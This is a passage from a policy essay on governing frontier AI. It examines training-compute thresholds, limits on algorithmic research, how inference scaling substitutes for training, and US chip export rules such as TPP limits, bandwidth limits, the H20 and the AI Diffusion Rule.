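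A 90-day training run at 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100s, and satellites could easily detect a facility that large. If training became three times as efficient each year, an equivalent run would need only 10,000 H100s after about 13 months and 1,200 after three years. Inspectors would then have to look for prohibited training in facilities of the size a university or hospital group might own.

### Slowing the algorithms

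Defenders of compute thresholds know that the thresholds have to change over time. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts at most thirty days unless an executive council led by the United States and China approves it. Tests on newly trained models would show when a revision was due. The draft also provides for a full review conference every three years, but at threefold progress a year, a threshold left unchanged between conferences would be 27 times too high by the next one.

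Revising the threshold keeps it at the right level but doesn't stop that level from falling, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research that lowers it. Members would control or prohibit work on better methods for training general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

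The draft exempts research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it. They also argue that few people are involved, because the leading companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff. Their estimate of about 70,000 for attendance at the main AI conferences gives a better idea of how many researchers might need to ask whether the rules applied to them.

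The exemption would be hard to apply to methods used in many fields. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation, a specific civil application. It later became the basis of GPT-3, and Whisper also uses it. An official reviewing the work in 2017 would have had good reason to exempt it, which would have let through one of the largest single reductions in training compute on record. A stricter official would have stopped it, but would also have held back translation and speech recognition. The list of approved techniques adds another obstacle for runs above 10^22 FLOP, since a weather service with a new kind of model would have to get the method approved before training it at that scale.

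Some of the restrictions would make ordinary use more expensive. The research ban, as Scher and colleagues explain it, covers advances in inference algorithms, and more efficient chips would lower the cost of every discharge summary. A state that cannot buy new chips depends on these improvements, so the ban that would keep the threshold from falling would also leave the state less able to meet growing demand from its hospitals and schools.

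Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. A supplier club that denied frontier training to outsiders while its own companies continued it would have a more immediate problem, because its members' discoveries, at least those published or leaked, would keep reducing the compute an excluded state needed. The club would therefore have to keep lowering its compute threshold.

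## Whether running models longer makes up for less training

A training-compute threshold counts the operations used to train a model but not those used to run it. This omission matters because users can often get better results from the same weights by using more computing power on each run, a practice called inference scaling. A smaller model that runs for long enough might then do the dangerous work that a ban on large training runs was meant to prevent. If so, the threshold would miss part of the danger, and suppliers would also want to restrict inference, which hospitals and offices depend on.

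### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams

The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. Asked whether two of a patient's drugs interact, the hospital's model could reply in ten tokens, or it could first write several thousand tokens of working, setting out how the body breaks down each drug and correcting a mistake along the way. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own working, so it can build on intermediate results. OpenAI released o1, the first of these "reasoning" models, in late 2024. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that a non-reasoning model of similar scale would have needed ten times the training compute to match reasoning models on three tests of science and mathematics.

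Another method is to run the model many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. The user must then find the successful attempt. A computer can run a program against a set of tests or check a formal proof line by line, so one success in 300 is enough for those tasks. A treatment plan has no comparable check. The user can take the most common answer, but if the model is right only 1% of the time, that answer will usually be wrong.

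Developers also run many copies of a model as a team of agents, each with tools and its own part of the task. Unlike copies that attempt a task separately, these agents exchange messages, so one can take up an idea that another has found or abandoned. A team costs more to run because its members use tokens to read each other's work.

The best evidence on how much these methods help comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets, on tests of software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they were told whether each answer was correct. Scores in software and mathematics kept rising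 well beyond the usual budgets. AISI's summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

Computer attacks gained the most from longer runs. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, seven models attacked a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. An attacker's agent can tell at once whether it has got into a machine, whereas a model giving medical advice gets no such signal.

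McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models gained more from the large budgets than older ones did. This supports the case for a threshold, because it suggests that extra inference is most useful to whoever already has the best model. But the newer models differ in training methods as well as training compute, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Inference in deployment and inference in training

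Most of this debate now relies on a distinction that the philosopher Toby Ord drew in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), between inference that a developer or user runs to do tasks with a finished model and inference that a developer uses to make a model. Both make a training threshold less effective, but for different reasons.

In deployment, the model's training never crosses the line. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives the rule of thumb behind such examples:

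Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten thousand times more inference is an increase of four orders of magnitude, or four factors of ten. Under the rule, that is equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more training, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

A regulator could count deployment inference toward the limit, but the rule would then depend on how people use a model. A hospital and a code-breaker might run the same weights on the same chips, and only the code-breaker would exceed the limit, perhaps months after a regulator had cleared the model.

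Heavy inference limits how widely anyone can use a dangerous ability. If each task takes 100 times the computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This gives some protection against an AI system suddenly replacing whole professions, but little against someone who needs only a few answers. Ord's example is information for obtaining chemical or biological weapons.

In a February 2025 essay, Ord warned that inference scaling could break governance by training thresholds. Ord softened the claim in the October version, writing that inference scaling complicates the strategy. Ord also added that the most capable models will probably still be ones trained with a great deal of compute, and that gains from inference scaling often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

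A threshold can in principle include inference done during training, as the EU's AI Act does, but outsiders may not see it happening. Ord points out that the Act requires oversight only once a developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could improve a model substantially in private. The gains also outlast the extra computation, because a model that has learned from the results of long reasoning may need much less reasoning to repeat them. Anyone who obtains its weights then gets that ability at the ordinary price of inference.

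### How inference chips help to train models

Training uses inference mainly in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer wants a model to write better software and has 10,000 programming problems with automatic tests. The model first writes several solutions to each problem. This step, which engineers call rollout, is ordinary inference. A program then runs the tests and scores the solutions, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The machines that generate solutions then load the new weights and write the next batch.

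Rollout, the stage of reinforcement learning in which the model generates answers, takes up much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured the first 60 steps of a reinforcement learning run for a model with 32 billion parameters. Rollout took 49% of the time with answers of the length found in commercial traffic and 58% with longer reasoning. Other papers give higher estimates. *BatchGen* (2026) puts rollout at 60% to 80% of training time, and *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at up to 70% of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.

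Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on every token. Generation takes up a larger share of the time because memory bandwidth limits its speed, as it does when serving customers. If the developer keeps only one in ten solutions for training, generation rises to about three-quarters of the arithmetic. A regulator who counted only the operations that change weights would then miss most of the run's arithmetic.

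One group of machines can generate solutions and another can update the weights. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a growing number of systems in which the two groups work in parallel and the training machines accept solutions from slightly older versions of the model. The generating machines send finished text and occasionally receive new weights, so they don't need most of the constant communication that a pre-training cluster requires. A fleet bought to run a customer-service model could generate solutions at night. Ansari warns that as training and inference grow more alike, regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between them.

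Inference also produces training data more directly. A developer can have a model write many proofs or programs using long reasoning, discard those that fail a check, and pre-train the next model on the rest. Repeating this process, called iterated distillation and amplification, could make each model better than the last. Amplification uses extra inference to improve the current model's answers, and distillation trains a model to give those better answers without the extra inference.

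The process has worked very well in the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with random weights. It played batches of 25,000 games against itself, calling the model thousands of times to search through possible moves, and then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its estimated Elo rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final model still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

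Most work that people give to language models has no exact test of success like Go's rule for who has won. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet visibly made the full loop work for language models, but there are signs of parts of it. He cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on the output of o1, and that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. The ingredients are also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on a widely used index of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging gave factors from 27 to 32,000.

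Researchers dispute how efficiently reinforcement learning uses compute. Ord has estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute in deployment takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer outputs, but finds the estimate weak. The estimate relies mainly on slopes in an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its compute axis, and methods have probably improved since.

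The MIRI draft separately limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, partly to restrict gains of this kind. Generating a token and training on it takes 8 operations per parameter, so the hospital's 70-billion-parameter model could train on about 180 billion tokens of its own output before reaching the limit. To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to notice that a fleet of inference chips was producing training data instead of answers for customers.

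### The exchange rate between training and inference

How much deployment inference undermines a threshold depends on how much of it is needed to replace a given amount of training. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI made the standard estimate in 2023 by comparing five techniques, including repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save around one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference by increasing the other by somewhat more than one. They thought a combination of techniques might save two or three orders. Where a computer can check answers with little computation, they expected that a millionfold increase in inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training.

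Ruiloba Portilla tested the relationship on newer models by combining public results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The analysis groups models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used on a test, then averages the ten best scores in each group. The tests cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents.

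In every period studied, scores rose as models used more tokens, then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to compensate, and that training compute thresholds therefore remain useful.

The figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude doesn't match the numbers given for it. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 orders would be a factor of about 25.

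| Estimate | Extra inference to replace 10 times more training | Extra inference to replace 100 times more training |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, as Ruiloba Portilla summarises them | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 10,000 times |
| The 0.7 rule in Ord's February essay | 27 times | 720 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated figure | 25 times | 630 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14 times | 210 times |

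The last column assumes that the exchange rate holds over two orders of magnitude, which the plateaus make doubtful. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says the tradeoff works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

Even the corrected figure is imprecise, because each group pools models whose training compute differs by up to a factor of about three. If the two groups start a factor of ten apart, the models being compared could differ in training compute by a factor of 3 to 32. The true exchange rate could then be between 0.8 and 2.3 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute.

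Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so it uses less computation per token. Under the standard recipe for dividing compute between a model's size and its data, it would have about a third of the parameters, so generating 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much arithmetic. Many developers depart from that recipe, but accounting for model size means that replacing training with inference takes less extra computation than either 1.2 or 1.4 suggests.

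In a comparison of two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, the benefit of running a model longer varied with the task. The larger model had nine times the training compute of the smaller one. It gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service work. Ruiloba Portilla infers that running models longer replaces training best on harder tasks. These results suggest the opposite, since the less-trained model gained less from each extra token on SciCode, the harder test. However, they come from only two settings for each model.

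The analysis's largest omission is repeated attempts with selection, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls the most common form of inference scaling. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest savings from this method. The budgets studied are also small. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens is at most about 8,000 per question. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by reasoning longer in a single attempt, but it provides little evidence about what thousands of agents could do if they worked for days on a problem whose solution a computer can check.

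### Navier–Stokes and HAWK

OpenAI ran an effort of that kind in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Some groups tried to prove that such a breakdown was possible, while others tried to disprove it. Staff used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check.

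The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra rates, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives gave the cost as "millions of dollars".

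Anthropic's attack on HAWK was much cheaper and closer to what a supplier club would worry about. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a way to halve HAWK's effective key length. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, a second worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

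The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Its supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice. A second search cost about the same and produced a billion tokens. It improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened a system in use. Checking the results could be harder than finding them. Two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES attack, although the HAWK attack runs from start to finish on a computer.

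Both companies used models at or beyond the public frontier. OpenAI's was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and still in training during the search. These cases therefore show what large amounts of inference can add to frontier training, but not whether inference can replace it. Nobody has shown that a model trained with less than 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP could have found either result with any number of agents.

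*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, offers the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a case where running a model longer made up for less training. R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a fixed threshold can miss a model near the frontier of its day, but weaker evidence that longer reasoning replaced training, because o1 also reasons at length. R1's low training compute may be due as much to efficient training as to long answers.

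Caparelli Piochi also argues that agents' total inference can far exceed the compute used to train their model. It is hard for a single project to use that much. The break-even point for the hospital's model was 45 trillion tokens, and the Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 1/350 of that. They also read text, but even ten times as many tokens would fall far short. Their small size makes such projects harder to control, because a project that used that much inference would at least be conspicuous.

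### One fleet for offices and research

The chips behind the Navier–Stokes proof did the same kind of work as chips that answer customers' questions. OpenAI has not published the size of its model, so the amount of computing can only be roughly estimated. The agents wrote about 410,000 tokens a second. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and the chips reach a tenth of their peak speed while generating text, about 820 H100s could produce text at that rate. The total computation would be 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fortieth of the MIRI draft's threshold for banning a training run. A model ten times larger would need ten times as many chips, and its total would still be below the threshold. Processing the text that the agents read would add to both the number of chips and the total computation.

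Smaller searches need very little hardware. OpenAI used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. At the same rate per agent, that search would need about eight H100s, though fitting the model's weights in memory might take more. The AES search's billion tokens, spread over a week, would need three or four. Either search could run on one of the 16-chip clusters that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities.

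The state in the earlier example, with 10,000 H100s all busy with ordinary work, could mount a search the size of the Navier–Stokes effort if it had a good enough model. It would need to divert 820 of the chips, or 8%, from offices and shops for four days, and customers might notice slower replies. A supplier couldn't prevent this by selling only chips suited to inference, since the search runs on those chips, or by setting a training threshold, since the search involves no training. Cutting the number of chips would help only if the cut were drastic. If the state had only 82 H100s and used them all for the search, generating the same number of tokens would take 37 days, but the state would have lost over 99% of the computing power its hospitals and businesses were using.

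A limit on the tokens spent on each task looks more selective. It would not affect the hospital's summaries, which use only 3,500 tokens each, and the results on HealthBench suggest that much medical advice would be only slightly worse. Software companies would lose more. In AISI's tests, the token budgets that helped models carry out computer attacks also helped them repair and write ordinary programs, so a cap of a million tokens would eliminate the 25% gain on software tasks. A user could also evade the limit by splitting a search into many small requests that look unrelated.

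Someone would also have to enforce such a cap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main existing and proposed training-compute regimes place no obligations on inference, and assesses twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. A club that worries about concentrated inference therefore has a reason to keep the chips in its members' data centres, or to refuse them altogether.

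The strength of that reason depends on which model the state can run. If its best model is well below the frontier, the plateaus and the higher scores of better-trained models suggest that extra inference will close only part of the gap, so a ban on frontier training still prevents a good deal. If it can download or rent a model near the frontier, the ban does little to limit what its chips can do. The suppliers' position also weakens over time, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, according to a very rough estimate by Epoch AI. At that rate, a search that cost $100,000 in 2026 would cost between $1,000 and $4,000 two years later, and a fleet that could barely run one such search alongside its office work could run dozens.

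## Why controls on chips reach beyond training

The argument's second premise is that suppliers can enforce a training threshold without withholding the chips and services that other work needs. This is difficult because an export official has to decide on a shipment before anyone has used the chips. The licence application names a product, a quantity and a buyer, while a training-compute threshold applies to a computation that may happen a year later in another country. The same H100s could pre-train the hospital's model one month and generate its discharge summaries the next.

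The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) acknowledged part of this problem in its October 2023 chip rule. Responding to a comment about the benefits of trade with China, it wrote that military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civil purposes. BIS therefore regulates what a chip can do, and the second premise depends on whether any measurable property of a chip separates frontier training from ordinary use.

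### The limits BIS has tried

The main measure is TPP, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. Multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from lowering the figure by quoting a different number format.

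Under the first rule, in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China only if it scored 4,800 or more on an early version of this measure and its links to other chips reached a set speed. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives that speed as 600 gigabytes a second. The link limit came closer to singling out training than any later one, because pre-training across thousands of chips depends on constant communication. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the processing power of the A100 and H100 but links of 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the state of the art, on 2,048 H800s.

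By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. It dropped link speed from the definition of a controlled chip, so that a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. BIS explained that buyers could otherwise combine many small data-centre chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones. For example, seven chips with a TPP of 2,300 each would roughly equal an H100. If each had a processor area of 200 square millimetres, its density would be 11.5, well above the limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

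The 2023 rule also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres. Exporters could send more powerful gaming chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for its review. These provisions spare gamers, but a hospital that wants to run a large language model would normally buy a data-centre chip. A typical high-end gaming card at the time had 24 gigabytes of memory, so the hospital would need at least three cards to hold its 70-gigabyte model and a fourth for working data.

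Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced data-centre chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy by introducing case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The table compares Nvidia's main data-centre chips with these limits.

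| Chip | TPP | Link speed, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Licence needed for China since | Below both 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | October 2022 | Yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 | October 2023 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | October 2022 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 | Yes |
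| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Its release | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Its release | No |

### Why a bandwidth limit falls mainly on inference

A chip reads all of a model's active weights for each token it generates, so its top speed for one user, in tokens per second, is its memory bandwidth divided by the size of those weights. For the hospital's 70-gigabyte model, the maximum is 69 tokens per second on an H200, 93 on a chip exactly at the 2026 limit, and 114 on a B200.

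Pre-training processes thousands of tokens each time the chip reads the model's weights from memory. For a batch of 4,000 tokens, the arithmetic would take an H100 about 1.7 seconds, while reading the 16-bit weights once would take 0.04 seconds. Spreading the model over several chips shortens both times in proportion. Halving the memory bandwidth would halve how fast the chip generates text for one user, but it would slow this part of pre-training by only a few per cent. Training also moves other data through memory, so the actual slowdown would be larger, but training would still lose much less than half its speed.

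Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the model spends much of the run generating answers. A supplier could use this to defend a bandwidth limit, but BIS gives no reason for setting it at 6,500. Of the two chips BIS names as examples, AMD's MI325X is just below both limits and the H200 is about a quarter below them. The simplest explanation is that officials set the limits to fit chips they had already decided to allow.

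The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also been open about restricting inference. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, notes that BIS began restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and describes this memory as critical to both training and inference at scale. The rule also lists what officials check when an exporter gives notice of a less powerful chip for China, including whether the chip's memory bandwidth exceeds 1,000 gigabytes a second.

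A supplier that wanted to restrict training but spare inference would tightly limit a chip's arithmetic speed and leave its memory bandwidth alone. The January 2026 rule does nearly the opposite. Its limit on total processing performance (TPP) allows the H200, and 32,000 H200s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. Its bandwidth limit would exclude a chip with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory, even though that chip would suit a hospital or a call centre better than the H200.

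The rule's other conditions concern the buyer and the quantity, and none limits the size of a training run. Exporters must certify that the chips are not for military use and that the buyer will screen its remote customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. So few applications suggest that cloud companies would be buying in bulk, and a Chinese hospital would probably benefit only as a customer of one.

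### The H20

Nvidia's H20 is the closest example of a chip that a training-only restriction should leave uncontrolled. Nvidia designed it for China after the October 2023 rule, which left chips with a total processing performance (TPP) between 1,600 and 2,400 uncontrolled if their performance density was below 3.2. The H20's TPP is just below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9 on an H100-sized processor of 814 square millimetres, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. It performs only 15% as many operations a second as an H100, but it has 20% more memory and 20% more memory bandwidth.

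The two chips are nearly equal for the hospital. If a doctor's request has 3,000 tokens of notes and the summary is 500 tokens long, reading the notes takes at least 0.4 seconds on an H100 and 2.8 on an H20, because reading speed depends on arithmetic. Writing the summary depends on bandwidth, and takes 10.4 seconds on the H100 and 8.8 on the H20. The total is 10.9 seconds on the H100 and 11.6 on the H20. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering, the H20 finishes in roughly 3 minutes, about half a minute sooner than the H100. The H20 stays faster until the provider handles about 20 requests together, when its slower arithmetic starts to slow it down.

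A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 217,000 H20s, compared with 32,000 H100s. That is a real obstacle, but large sales can overcome it. Nvidia reported selling $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Press reports put the price at $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, which implies 300,000 to 380,000 chips. If one developer had bought them all and found the power and buildings, it could have completed the run. A supplier that sells unlimited numbers of inference chips therefore also sells the means to train, at a higher cost per FLOP.

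In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. High memory bandwidth, which made the H20 good at inference, was now enough to subject a chip to controls. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

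The government reversed course that summer and agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power, and the January 2026 rule followed.

The H20 falls below both of that rule's limits but would struggle to meet its conditions. The rule caps exports to China at half of the same product's American sales, and the H20 has almost no American sales because Nvidia made it for China. The rule favours a chip that is good at training over one that is poor at it because its conditions protect the supply of chips to American customers, an aim that may be sensible but has little to do with frontier training.

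There is a serious case for controlling the H20, because fast inference chips may help a rival build better models. Running a model for longer can substitute for some training, and reinforcement learning relies on inference. On this reasoning, denying a rival frontier training also requires restricting inference. Defenders of a training-only restriction would have to allow H20 sales, perhaps in limited numbers, and accept that the chips would give some help to training.

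### A rule that claimed to be narrow

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is a good test of premise 2 because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed the rule was narrow and wrote detailed provisions to keep it narrow. The rule required a licence to export advanced data-centre chips to any country, though companies from 18 close allies could generally buy them without one. Most other countries faced limits on quantity. In the preamble, BIS said its controls would address the starkest risks at the frontier and would "not affect the vast majority of AI technology".

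Several provisions support this. The rule placed no new restrictions on API access, and exporters needed no licence for the weights of open-weight models. Each buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, which could perform 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a little less than the hospital's model needed for pre-training. Running inference at a tenth of their peak speed, they could produce about 30 million discharge summaries a day, more than any hospital would need.

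In its formal comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, called the claim "simply incorrect". It argued that the rule imposed a worldwide licensing system on mainstream computing products, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster, and reached industries such as gaming, education and agriculture. Its members stood to lose sales, so its predictions of damage to the industry deserve some scepticism, but its description of the rule can be checked against the rule's text.

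The association was largely right about use. A school and an AI developer buying the same chip faced the same licence requirement, and the low-volume exemption distinguished between them only by quantity. The association overstated its case about cluster size, since the exemption and the larger allowances all depended on quantity. A data-centre operator that met strict security conditions could hold chips totalling up to 5.06 billion TPP in one country by 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. That many H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. BIS chose these allowances to keep such operators about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected the most advanced models to need.

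The association's strongest objection was that exporters could use the exemption only for direct sales to the final owner, not for sales through distributors. A hospital that wanted 16 H100s would use less than 1% of its annual allowance, but it might well buy them from a local reseller, in which case the exemption would not apply. BIS wanted to know who ended up with the chips. The association replied that manufacturers of data-centre equipment usually know the customer even when a distributor handles the sale.

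The cap on each country was cruder still. A country could buy up to 790 million TPP under ordinary licences through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and BIS could double this for governments that gave security assurances. The association pointed out that India and Luxembourg would receive the same amount. That is one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg. A uniform cap makes some sense if the aim is to stop any country from building a frontier cluster, since a cluster of a given size is equally capable anywhere. But ordinary use grows with population, so the same cap would restrict Indian offices and hospitals long before Luxembourg's.

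The association's other complaints were weaker. It said the low-volume limit was already out of date because some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP within two years. But the limit applied to the combined TPP of a buyer's chips, so the buyer could still get the same computing power from fewer, faster chips and would run short only if its needs grew. The association also warned that chips passing through several countries during manufacture would count repeatedly against national caps, but the rule excluded shipments under its manufacturing exemption from those caps.

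The Bureau of Industry and Security did not claim that its controls were narrow for the countries the United States most wanted to exclude. The rule left existing restrictions on China and other arms-embargoed countries in place. The bureau explained that military and intelligence services there could benefit from even small quantities of advanced chips. If a few dozen chips are a threat, no low-volume exemption is safe, because an army could also use any chips that a hospital could buy. The rule's protections for ordinary use were for countries that Washington trusted at least partly.

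BIS announced in May 2025, before most buyers had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, so its practical effects were never seen. According to Morrison Foerster, a November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it and extended controls to remote access through foreign data centres. The new rule also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS cited the risk that buyers in those countries would pass chips on, so a Brazilian hospital can need a licence because other buyers in Brazil might do so.

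### The buyer's headquarters

A buyer's ownership can matter more than its use of the chips. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that exporters need a licence for any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer operates. This requirement dates from November 2023. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it did.

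If a Hungarian family and a Chinese group each own a car-parts factory in Hungary and want the same chips to inspect welds, only the Chinese-owned factory needs a licence under this requirement. BIS drew this distinction because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. But a factory's ownership is a poor guide to whether anyone will use its chips for frontier training, and a few chips for inspecting welds could not train a frontier model.

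The January 2026 rule oddly gives a cloud company in Shanghai a better chance of obtaining H200s than a hospital in Beirut. Its case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse the same chips to a Chinese-owned factory in Hungary, and to anyone in the other arms-embargoed countries. That group has long included Haiti and Lebanon, which have no frontier developers.

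### The supercomputer precedent

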